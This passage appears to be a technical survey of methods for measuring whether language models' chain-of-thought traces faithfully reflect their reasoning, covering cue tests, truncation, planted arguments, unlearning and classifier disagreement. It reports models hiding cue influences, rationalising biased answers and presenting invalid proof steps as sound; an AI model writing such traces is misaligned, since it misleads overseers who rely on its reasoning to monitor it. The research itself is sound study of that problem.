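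Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When the question was reversed, it again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Neither trace mentions that the order of the names might matter.

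Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs from facts about places, films, books and other subjects, and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points.
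- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The first condition excludes errors caused by simple ignorance. A model that wrongly believes Y is bigger will get both questions wrong, so its accuracy is the same on both. The other two conditions limit the count to contradictions that fit a general bias, since isolated ones could be accidents.

The highest rate was 13.49%, for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens had 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude's rate was slightly higher with a budget of 64,000 tokens. On some questions, it invented reasons for a yes or a no with the larger budget, after declining to answer for lack of information with the smaller one.

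Earlier versions of the study reported higher rates, from 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell as Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions. They estimate the remaining ambiguity at around 2%, which matters most for models with low rates. When they drew 100 answers per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, on average 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified as unfaithful. So there is good evidence that models sometimes give unfaithful reasoning, but the small differences between the models with the lowest rates mean little.

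The cause of the contradictions is harder to establish. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the model already leans towards one answer and then builds a case for it. They report signs of this leaning in the model's internal representations before it starts to reason. Alternatively, changing the order of the names may change which facts the model recalls, in which case each trace could be an accurate account of its own run. In a median of 52% of the unfaithful pairs, the two traces cited inconsistent facts but did not switch arguments, so inconsistent recall remains a possible explanation for many of them. In a median of 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the river, so recall cannot explain those cases. Arcuschin and colleagues say that they have not definitively settled the direction of cause and effect.

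The same study found another kind of concealment in answers to 215 hard mathematics problems from the Putnam competition for university students. Sometimes a model reached the right answer through a plainly illogical step that it presented as sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, tried one case for $n = 2$, found that it failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had shown no solution existed for any $n \ge 2$. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step invalid. This suggests that the model could have recognised the gap, but not that it did so while writing.

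### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute what researchers conclude from cue tests. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they hold that an explanation short enough to read must leave something out. On this view, a trace that does not mention the professor may be incomplete without being false, because the steps it does report may be real.

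One study first tested three small models on three sets of questions and reproduced the usual finding that models often switch their answers because of a cue without admitting it. In every setting, the trace did not mention the cue in at least 80% of the switches. The study then applied other tests of faithfulness to these failed traces. One test replaces the whole trace with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed traces passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. These traces affected the answer even though they did not mention the cue.

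Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would admit the cue if it had more attempts. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept the $n$ whose answers had switched, of which $c$ admitted the cue. The probability that a random selection of $k$ of these contains at least one admission is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With the professor cue, this figure came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$ for Google's gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. It hardly rose with the black-square and metadata cues. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, since extra attempts would not help a model whose reasoning was unfaithful.

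This is the weakest part of their case, because the measure must rise with $k$ whenever some responses admit the cue and others don't. If 3 of 20 switched responses admit it, faithful@1 is 15% and faithful@8 is 81%. If only 1 in 100 does, faithful@1 is 1% and faithful@8 is 8%, which looks nearly flat. Different rates at faithful@1 could therefore produce the contrast between the professor and the other cues. A user also normally sees only one trace, so it doesn't help them much that another attempt might have mentioned the professor.

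Their causal evidence is stronger. Let $x$ be the plain question and $c$ its trace, $x_h$ the question with the cue and $c_h$ the trace that the model writes in response to it, and $p_h$ the probability that the model gives to the cued answer. Zaman and Srivastava separate two effects:

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)].$$

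Adding the cue but keeping the original trace measures the direct effect. Removing the cue but inserting the trace it produced measures the indirect effect. Suppose the model gives D a probability of 10% with the plain question and its own trace. If adding only the professor cue raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If inserting only the new trace raises it to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 percentage points. In the experiments with the professor cue and the three small models, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every model and set of questions, even though these traces did not mention the professor.

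So the cue often worked partly through the trace, which means that not all such traces were added after the decision. But a trace can affect the answer and still mislead readers about what influenced it. If a model wrote a false calculation ending in D only because the professor favoured D, the calculation would still push the model towards D. The indirect effect would be large, but readers would have the wrong idea of why the model reached D.

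The judge in this study was also poor. Against the researchers' own annotations, only 36% of the admissions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply about 1.16 real admissions for each reported one, so the errors roughly cancel out in the overall rate, but the verdicts on individual traces are unreliable. As a check, Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis test and one other on traces that contained none of the cue's wording, and their conclusions did not change.

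Zaman and Srivastava describe the cue test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence that changed its answer, and recommend using it alongside tests that intervene on the trace. If the admission rate is low, readers can't conclude that an influence of that kind was absent just because the trace doesn't mention it, whether the model left it out to save space or for some other reason. A low rate does not show that the reasoning in the trace is false. A high rate is a reason to trust the trace only about the kinds of cue that the experimenter tested. In Chua and Evans's tests, DeepSeek-R1 admitted the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, but it never admitted that a user's doubts had changed its answer.

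## Tests of whether the answer depends on the trace

A cue test checks whether a trace reports one known influence on the answer, but not whether the rest of the trace affected the answer. To test that, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes, as the experimenter did in the coat example by deleting the calculation. Some newer methods leave the text unchanged and alter the model's weights or block its access to part of the text.

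### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four interventions on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. They illustrate the interventions with the question of what 5! equals. In the original trace, the model writes out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, calculates that this is 120 and gives 120 as the answer.

- Truncation keeps only the first sentence, with the product written out, and makes the model answer immediately. It answers 50.
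- To insert a mistake, a second model rewrites one sentence so that the product comes to 100. The original model continues the trace from there and answers 100.
- To paraphrase the trace, a model rewords it, for example by writing "times" instead of the multiplication sign. The answer is still 120.
- Filler replaces the whole trace with dots. The model answers 100.

Truncating the trace or inserting mistakes into it tests for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. Replacing the trace with filler tokens tests whether the model benefits only from the computation that extra tokens allow. Paraphrasing the trace tests whether its wording carries information that a human reader would miss.

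In the experiments, filler did not raise accuracy, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals. This is evidence against hidden computation and hidden codes, at least in a 2023 model whose traces averaged four sentences. Zaman and Srivastava ran a variant of the filler test, the ellipsis test, on traces that hid a cue, but they measured whether the answer changed rather than accuracy.

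Truncating a trace after each sentence produces a curve. Let $s(t)$ be the share of runs in which the model, given only the first fraction $t$ of its trace, gives the same answer as with the whole trace. The area over the curve is

$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - s(t)\bigr)\,dt,$$

which is the average rate of disagreement with the final answer over all the cutting points. It is 0 if the answer is settled before the trace begins, and it grows the later the answer settles.

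Suppose agreement is 0.4 with no trace, 0.5 after 25% of the trace, 0.7 after 50%, 0.9 after 75% and 1.0 at the end. Joining these points with straight lines gives four strips, each 0.25 wide, with average heights of 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. The area under the curve is $0.25 \times 2.80 = 0.70$, so the area above it is 0.30.

Lanham and colleagues calculated this area separately for traces of each length and took a weighted average. They did the same for inserted mistakes, using the position of the mistake instead of the cutting point.

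| Questions | Area over the curve: truncation | Area over the curve: mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
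| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed more than 60% of the answers in algebra but fewer than 10% in each of the three sets of science questions. How much the answers depended on the trace did not predict how much it improved accuracy. The trace hardly improved accuracy on LogiQA, which had the second-highest dependence, and reduced it on HellaSwag, where dependence was about the same as on MMLU. Lanham and colleagues also warn that a trace may be faithful even if it is post-hoc, and may be unfaithful even if the answer depends on it. They designed each test to rule out one kind of failure, not to prove that a trace is faithful.

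### Agreement that comes from a favourite letter

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a cheaper measure: how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. For questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$, let $a_0(x)$ be the model's answer to $x$ without a trace and $a_1(x)$ its answer with one. Then

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[a_0(x_j) = a_1(x_j)\bigr].$$

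The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so $U$ is the share of questions on which the trace makes no difference. Among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the one with 13 billion had the lowest $U$, and larger models depended less on their traces.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They noticed that a weak model may give the same answer twice simply because it favours one letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the options of each question $x$ to make a version $\tilde{x}$ and measured how often the model, without a trace, chose the same letter both times:

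$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[a_0(x_j) = a_0(\tilde{x}_j)\bigr], \qquad U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}.$$

Suppose a small model almost always picks A, so $U$ and $N$ are both 0.9. Its corrected score is 1, so its habit of picking A explains all the agreement. A capable model might also have a $U$ of 0.9 but find the right option wherever it moves. With four options, the right one keeps its old letter about a quarter of the time, so $N$ is about 0.25 and the corrected score is 3.6. The corrected score is useful only for comparing models, and it is not a percentage because it can exceed 1.

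After the correction, the smallest models no longer looked especially unfaithful. In the Llama 2 family, larger models still depended less on their traces, but the trend seemed to begin below 7 billion parameters rather than at 13 billion.

Bentham and colleagues then found that the corrected score closely tracked accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.74 (1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a line). They doubt that a score so closely tied to accuracy is very informative about faithfulness. But $R^2$ was only 0.025 before the correction, and the correction probably created part of the link. $N$ is low for models that can find the right option without a reasoning trace, so dividing by it raises their scores.

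Bentham and colleagues also suggest that the weights of large models may already contain the knowledge stated in the trace. If so, a model could give the same answer with and without a trace even though the trace accurately describes what it knows.

### Planting a flawed argument

*RFEval* (February 2026) replaces the single wrong sentence with a whole argument and checks the reasoning that follows as well as the answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems across seven tasks, from code to legal decisions. The experimenters put this argument at the start of the tested model's trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. o3 also judged the "stance" of each part of the output, which is *RFEval*'s term for the answer that part supports.

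*RFEval* requires stance consistency and causal influence. An output is stance-consistent if each part supports the same answer as the text before it, or explicitly says what was wrong with that text. If the output $o$ has parts $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and $\iota$ equals 1 when a part passes this check,

$$\chi(o) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \iota(c_{1:i-1}, c_i).$$

The product is 1 only if every part passes. For causal influence, let $o$ be the output of the normal run, with reasoning $r$ and answer $a$, and let $o'$ be the output after the planted argument, with new reasoning $r'$ and answer $a'$. Writing $S$ for the stance of a part,

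$$\kappa(o,o') = \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(r') \neq S(r) \ \text{or} \ S(a') \neq S(a)\bigr].$$

In words, the planted argument must change the stance of the reasoning or of the answer. *RFEval* counts the model as faithful on a problem if $\chi(o)$, $\chi(o')$ and $\kappa(o,o')$ all equal 1. It includes only cases in which the planted argument opposes the model's own stance, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

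Suppose a model normally solves the coat question correctly, and the experimenter plants the argument that equal cuts and rises cancel out. If the model accepts this argument and answers A, it is faithful but wrong. If it calculates the correct answer, B, without mentioning the planted argument, *RFEval* calls this a silent correction and counts it as unfaithful. A reader would see an argument for A, then a calculation for B, with no explanation for the change.

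Across twelve open-weight reasoning models, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. Faithfulness scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Larger models were not reliably more faithful, since gpt-oss scored 32.1% with 20 billion parameters and 27.5% with 120 billion. Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument, not from a lack of influence.

The models did worst on code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), and best on legal decisions (70.2%). *RFEval*'s explanation is that a model must correct the error to get a program or a sum right, whereas a legal argument can proceed from a doubtful premise. After adjustment for model and task, accuracy and faithfulness were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.09$).

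*RFEval* also compares versions of the same model trained in different ways. The figures in brackets are the share of problems on which the planted argument opposed the model's own stance.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% (0.69) | 65.9% (0.42) |
| Supervised training on examples | 60.1% (0.74) | 61.4% (0.70) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% (0.54) | not tested |
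| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% (0.72) | 50.9% (0.73) |

MiMo scored 14 points lower and Olmo 10 points lower with reinforcement learning after supervised training than with supervised training alone. The comparison is reasonably fair because the two versions have similar shares of usable problems. However, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base MiMo model hardly changed its score, so the table does not show that reinforcement learning is harmful in general.

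*RFEval* suggests that rewards for format and correct answers do not encourage consistent reasoning. In line with this, one commonly used reward for writing out steps scored inconsistent outputs from the DeepSeek-R1 family slightly higher on average than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63).

### Removing one step at a time

A planted argument requires control over the trace, which companies often don't allow for their leading models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a study first posted in March 2026, use a test that works through an ordinary paid interface. They ask a model to reason step by step, delete one sentence of the response, show the model the question with the remaining sentences, and ask for the answer again. They also show it the question with each sentence alone. For a response with $n$ sentences and answer $y$,

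$$\text{Nec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[y_{-i} \neq y], \qquad \text{Suf} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[y_{i\text{ alone}} = y],$$

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{Nec} \times (1 - \text{Suf}).$$

Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the same answer on their own. The combined score, Step-Level Reasoning Capacity, is high when removing most of the sentences, one at a time, changes the answer and no single sentence is enough to produce it. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps to explain why a film review that read "very, very slow" is negative. Removing any one step left the answer unchanged, and each step alone was enough to produce it.

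Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks each and grouped them by training. The table gives necessity and then sufficiency for some of the models.

| Model | Group in the study | Sentiment of film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1% / 98.2% | 8.8% / 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 14.8% / 91.4% | 4.8% / 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | General-purpose | 16.5% / 79.5% | 1.4% / 90.9% |
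| MiniMax-M2.5 | General-purpose | 37.1% / 60.7% | 28.4% / 70.5% |
| o4-mini | Reinforcement learning | 88.3% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | Reinforcement learning | 39.8% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 5.7% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | Thinking tokens only | 1.4% / 96.8% | 15.7% / 83.1% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Thinking tokens only | 6.4% / 68.0% | 88.7% / 11.1% |

They also compared each model's accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning. They call reasoning "genuine" if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points and its necessity is above 20%, "scaffolding" if it raises accuracy that much but its necessity is 20% or less, and "decoration" if it meets neither condition. They conclude that most leading models produce decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the best predictor of genuine reasoning.

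The highest scores are doubtful. The film reviews have only two possible labels, so a model that lost the review's information and guessed would keep its original answer about half the time. Losing information should not push necessity far above 50%, yet o4-mini's is 88%. A single sentence should also recover the answer about half the time by chance, but it does so only 1.6% of the time. More likely, many of o4-mini's replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, and the program counted these as changes.

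Basu and Chakraborty report such a fault in their own work. When they corrected the program that read Claude Opus's answers about news topics, necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%. Kimi-K2.5's sentiment result may have the same fault. The model scored 0% when told to answer directly in three different formats. They take this as proof that it cannot answer without reasoning, but guessing would have been right about half the time.

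The study's grouping of models by training method is also questionable. xAI had not said how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, so Basu and Chakraborty classified it by its behavior in the tests, which makes the conclusion partly circular. DeepSeek made the 32B version of R1 through supervised training on the full R1's outputs, without a reinforcement learning stage of its own. The study is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning. *RFEval*'s comparison of versions of the same model is more informative, although it covers only two model families.

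The low necessity scores are more robust, because unreadable replies would have raised them. But the model still had the review or the problem in its input when it answered. GPT-5.4 can classify "very, very slow" as a complaint without the steps, so it could answer correctly whether or not it had used them the first time.

A trace can also contain more than one route to the answer. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain the low scores, because a model with $k$ independent routes has a necessity of at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes. But this reverses the inequality. Their bound implies that $k$ is at most 1,000, and it may be as low as 2. Suppose a trace solves the coat question once with a price of 100 and again by multiplying 0.8 by 1.2. Removing any one step leaves the other solution intact, so necessity is zero, even if the model used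 both.

### Changing the weights or blocking the text

The text of a trace is not the only place where its content exists. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), by Martin Tutek and colleagues, describes a method called FUR that removes the content of a step from the model's weights. Further training makes the model less likely to produce the step, and the experimenter then asks the question again. If $\mathcal{M}_\theta$ is the original model and $\mathcal{M}_{\theta,-i}$ is the model after unlearning step $i$, the basic score is

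$$F_i = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\mathcal{M}_{\theta,-i}(x) \neq \mathcal{M}_\theta(x)\bigr],$$

or 1 if unlearning the step changes the answer.

Tutek and colleagues check whether the training has removed the step (efficacy). Because the training might also damage the model in other ways, they check whether answers to other questions stay the same (specificity) and whether the model's MMLU score drops. With the best settings for each dataset, efficacy was good and the other two measures hardly changed.

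FUR tests whether the answer depends on the knowledge stated in a step, while truncation tests whether it depends on the written step itself. If a model answers the coat question using the stored fact that 20% of 80 is 16, unlearning that fact may change the answer even if the model never uses the written sentence. FUR would then count the step as faithful. Redundancy remains a problem, because a model that can also use the shortcut of multiplying 0.8 by 1.2 might still answer correctly after the unlearning.

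Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, instead measure which route information takes to the answer. They argue that in faithful reasoning, it travels from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, without a shortcut from prompt to answer. Let $x$ be the whole prompt including any hint, $T$ the trace and $A$ the answer. They require three properties:

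- Sufficiency: the trace is enough to predict the answer. The measure is the uncertainty of a separate model $q$ that reads only the trace, $H_q(A \mid T) = -\sum_a q(a \mid T)\log q(a \mid T)$, which should be low.
- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, or $I(x; A \mid T) \approx 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another.
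- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the trace, so changing the trace changes the answer.

To measure the last two, they stop the answer from drawing directly on part of the text by blocking the model's attention to it. They then calculate how far the answer probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{r(a)}$:

$$\text{direct effect} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid x,T) \,\|\, p(A \mid T)\bigr), \qquad \text{necessity} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid x,T) \,\|\, p(A \mid x)\bigr).$$

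Suppose a model normally gives answer D a probability of 90% and answer B 10%. If blocking the prompt makes each 50%, the direct effect is 0.53 bits. If blocking the trace changes nothing, necessity is 0, and the model took its answer from the prompt without using the trace.

Jia and colleagues also measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. They let $g_t$ be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss at token $t$. They define the direct effect as the share of the total that comes from the prompt $x$, $\sum_{t \in x} g_t / \sum_t g_t$, and necessity as the share that comes from the trace $T$, $\sum_{t \in T} g_t / \sum_t g_t$.

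They validated the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. The trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and in 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The uncertainty and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but necessity measured by divergence wrongly ranked the distilled model higher.

A possible reason is that when a model is nearly certain of answer $a^*$, this necessity reduces to $-\log p(a^* \mid x)$. This value is small whenever the model can get the same answer from the prompt alone, as it can when a hint in the prompt supplies that answer. Jia and colleagues also found that the direct effect measured by divergence becomes unreliable when a model is nearly certain, so they rely mainly on gradients. They based that choice on a comparison of only two models, which any measure has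 an even chance of ranking correctly.

Even when attention to the hint is blocked, the answer can still use information from the hint that the trace's words do not contain. The model processed the trace with access to the prompt, so its internal representation of the trace may carry this information. The sufficiency measure avoids this problem because the separate model receives only the words.

### Dependence that the stated steps do not explain

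An answer may depend heavily on the trace, but not in the way the trace suggests. In the coat example, the answer should follow from the sentence that gives the final price as 4 less than 100. If an unrelated earlier remark also affects the answer, the trace misrepresents which of its sentences the answer depends on. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure this mismatch.

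A language model first reads the trace and draws a graph of which steps support which. For each step $s_i$, it picks a set of earlier steps $\sigma(i)$ that is just enough to derive it from the question $x$. If the answer counts as the last step, $s_{n+1}$, the total dependence on earlier steps is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} I(s_i;\, s_{<i} \mid x).$$

This is the sum of what the earlier steps reveal about each later one, given the question. It splits exactly into two parts:

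$$D_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} I\bigl(s_i;\, s_{<i}\setminus\sigma(i) \mid x, \sigma(i)\bigr), \qquad D_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} I\bigl(s_i;\, \sigma(i) \mid x\bigr), \qquad D = D_1 + D_2.$$

$D_2$ is the dependence that the supporting steps explain, and $D_1$ is what the other earlier steps add. The unfaithfulness score is $D_1/D$. If the earlier steps provide 1 bit of information about the answer, and the supporting step accounts for 0.9 bits, the answer's own score is 0.1.

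To test the score, Liu and colleagues gave models private information and told them not to acknowledge it. When they told Qwen3-30B that an expert endorsed its original answer, the answer's score rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on another, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine several facts. The score for the whole trace did not rise. When they gave the model a secret outline of the intermediate steps instead, the whole-trace score rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on the questions that combine facts, but by only about one percentage point on each set of mathematics problems.

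So the score responds to hidden guidance and gives some indication of where the guidance acted, though most of the changes are small. Answers with higher scores also tended to be more uncertain (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets), but they were not consistently more or less likely to be correct.

Every term in $D$ is conditioned on the question, so $D$ does not measure the prompt's direct influence on the answer. If a professor's opinion in the prompt completely determined the answer, the trace would add almost nothing, and the answer's score would be a ratio of two tiny numbers. Liu and colleagues' score therefore can't replace Jia and colleagues' measure of the direct effect.

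The result also depends on the graph. When a trace solves a problem in two ways, either solution supports the answer, but the graph may list only one. Any further dependence on the other then counts as unfaithful. Liu and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when different models extract the graph, but acknowledge that the method needs a highly capable model.

### When a good model repairs the damage

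Suppose an experimenter changes the second sentence of the correct coat trace to "A 20% rise on 80 adds 20, which gives 100," and the model still answers B. The model may have ignored the trace, read the sentence and silently recalculated before continuing from 96, or openly corrected the sum by writing that 20% of 80 is 16, not 20. Lanham and colleagues' test does not distinguish these cases because it records only that the answer stayed the same. A test of robustness would give the model the top score in all three, which is the conflict that Wang and colleagues left open.

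In the last case, the model read the trace closely enough to find the error, which is good evidence that it was using the trace. *RFEval* appears to allow for this, since an explicit correction preserves stance consistency, but its formula also requires a change of stance in the reasoning or the answer. If the model rejects a planted argument at once and returns to its original reasoning and answer, $\kappa$ is 0 and the model counts as unfaithful. An *RFEval* score therefore partly measures how easily a model can be misled.

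The results on model size are also ambiguous. Larger models changed their answers less when Lanham and colleagues withheld the trace. These models may have relied less often on the traces they wrote, or they may have been better at working out the answer without one. The same ambiguity applies to *RFEval*'s low scores in mathematics and code, where errors are easiest to detect and correct.

Basu and Chakraborty prove that their score measures causal effects, assuming that the model treats a trace with a missing step as a genuine one. They acknowledge that the score is biased if the model detects the gap and compensates. As evidence that this doesn't happen, they cite similar results from shuffling the sentences. But a shuffled trace still contains all the information, so a model that uses its content could give the same answer as one that ignores it.

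They also tested whether models that depend more on their reasoning text are easier to mislead. They showed each of 11 models its own reasoning followed by a wrong answer and asked whether it agreed. Models with higher SLRC scores tended to agree more often, but the correlation of 0.53 could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.09$). Phi-4-reasoning had a higher SLRC score than DeepSeek-R1 (0.71 against 0.62) but agreed with the wrong answer less often (8.2% against 21.6%), so a model can do relatively well on both dependence and resistance to being misled.

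Experimenters can reduce the ambiguity by using only questions that the model fails without a trace. They can also make it answer immediately after the corrupted step, which leaves it little chance to correct the error, so an unchanged answer is stronger evidence that it was not using that step. If they let it continue writing, they can count open corrections separately from silent ones. Neither approach helps much with questions the model can answer without a trace, because it may give the same answer whether or not it used the one it wrote.

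## Whether the measures of faithfulness agree

Zaman and Srivastava found traces that failed one test of faithfulness, because they never mentioned a cue, but passed another, because they affected the answer. One of the tests may have given the wrong result, or the two may measure different things. Researchers have investigated this by applying several measures to the same traces, and by training models to score well on one measure and then checking their scores on the others. Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "faithful".

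### Different uses of the word

Jacovi and Goldberg call a trace faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse this with faithfulness to the input, which is how well a text agrees with what the user supplied. They also cite researchers, such as Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who judge faithfulness by whether the trace and the answer are correct.

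Suppose a leaflet says that a town's bridge opened in 1931 and its tunnel in 1950, and a user asks how many years apart they opened. Two models write the same trace: "The leaflet gives 1931 and 1950. 1950 − 1931 = 19, so the answer is 19." The first model took the dates from the leaflet and subtracted them. The second had memorised the figure 19 in training and would give it whatever dates the leaflet contained. The trace agrees with the leaflet and its steps and answer are correct, but it is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense only when the first model writes it. A measure that uses only the text and an answer key must give both models the same score. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing a date in the leaflet and checking whether the answer changes to match.

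Correctness also differs from faithfulness as experts label it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports expert labels for 1,183 traces. The experts labeled 185 (23%) of the 790 traces with correct answers unfaithful, and 189 (48%) of the 393 with wrong answers faithful. The correlation between correctness and faithfulness was 0.29, where 1 would mean that they always coincide.

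### Three classifiers on the same traces

Researchers who run the same cue test still have to decide what counts as an admission. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reused the 10,276 traces from *Lie to Me* in which a model had switched to the hinted answer, and classified them in three ways. The simplest was a keyword search for 38 patterns, such as a mention of what the professor suggested. The second, a "pipeline", ran the same search and passed the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, which voted. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 read every trace and judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

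The keyword search found admissions in 74.4% of the traces, the pipeline in 82.6% and Sonnet in 69.7%, a spread of 12.9 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the pipeline but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

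Two classifiers that accept most traces will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the classifiers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if their overall acceptance rates stayed the same but their verdicts were independent. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

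| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | κ | Admission found only by the pipeline | Admission found only by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 883 of 2,034 | 2 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 267 of 650 | 52 |
| An answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 151 of 1,531 | 297 |
| What the grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 313 of 2,829 | 230 |
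| An answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 432 of 3,232 | 141 |

(The table leaves out the keyword search, because its rates for single types of hint average about 82%, which does not fit its overall rate of 74.4%.)

For the professor's opinion, the classifiers agreed on 1,149 of the 2,034 traces, so $p_o = 0.565$. Their acceptance rates of 97.3% and 53.9% give $p_e = 0.537$, so $\kappa$ is $0.028/0.463 = 0.06$. This value is low almost entirely because of the 43.4-point gap between the rates, which limits $\kappa$ to at most 0.064. The pipeline accepted all but two of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet accepted.

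Young describes a typical disputed trace, in which the model notes that the professor suggested B and then reports that its own analysis also leads to B. The keyword search counts the mention as an admission, but Sonnet does not, because the trace presents the professor's view as incidental. Young thinks both readings are defensible. The stricter one seems better for a cue test, because the model chose a different answer before the hint appeared, so a trace that attributes the new answer only to the model's own analysis probably leaves out part of the reason.

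A difference in strictness could explain the classifiers' disagreement on this type of hint, but not on the metadata and grader hints, where each classifier accepted hundreds of traces that the other rejected. The overall rates for the grader hint differ by only 2.9 points, yet the classifiers disagreed on 543 of 2,829 traces, or 19%. Some disagreements may be errors, because the pipeline's panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace, and Sonnet sometimes took a vague phrase such as "expected format" as a reference to the metadata. No people labelled the traces, so the study cannot show which classifier was right more often.

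Classifiers can disagree about a property that is real, so Young goes too far in taking the results as evidence that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. His practical advice is sounder. He recommends that researchers publish the judge's full instructions, use at least two classifiers, and report the range of results.

### Measures against expert labels

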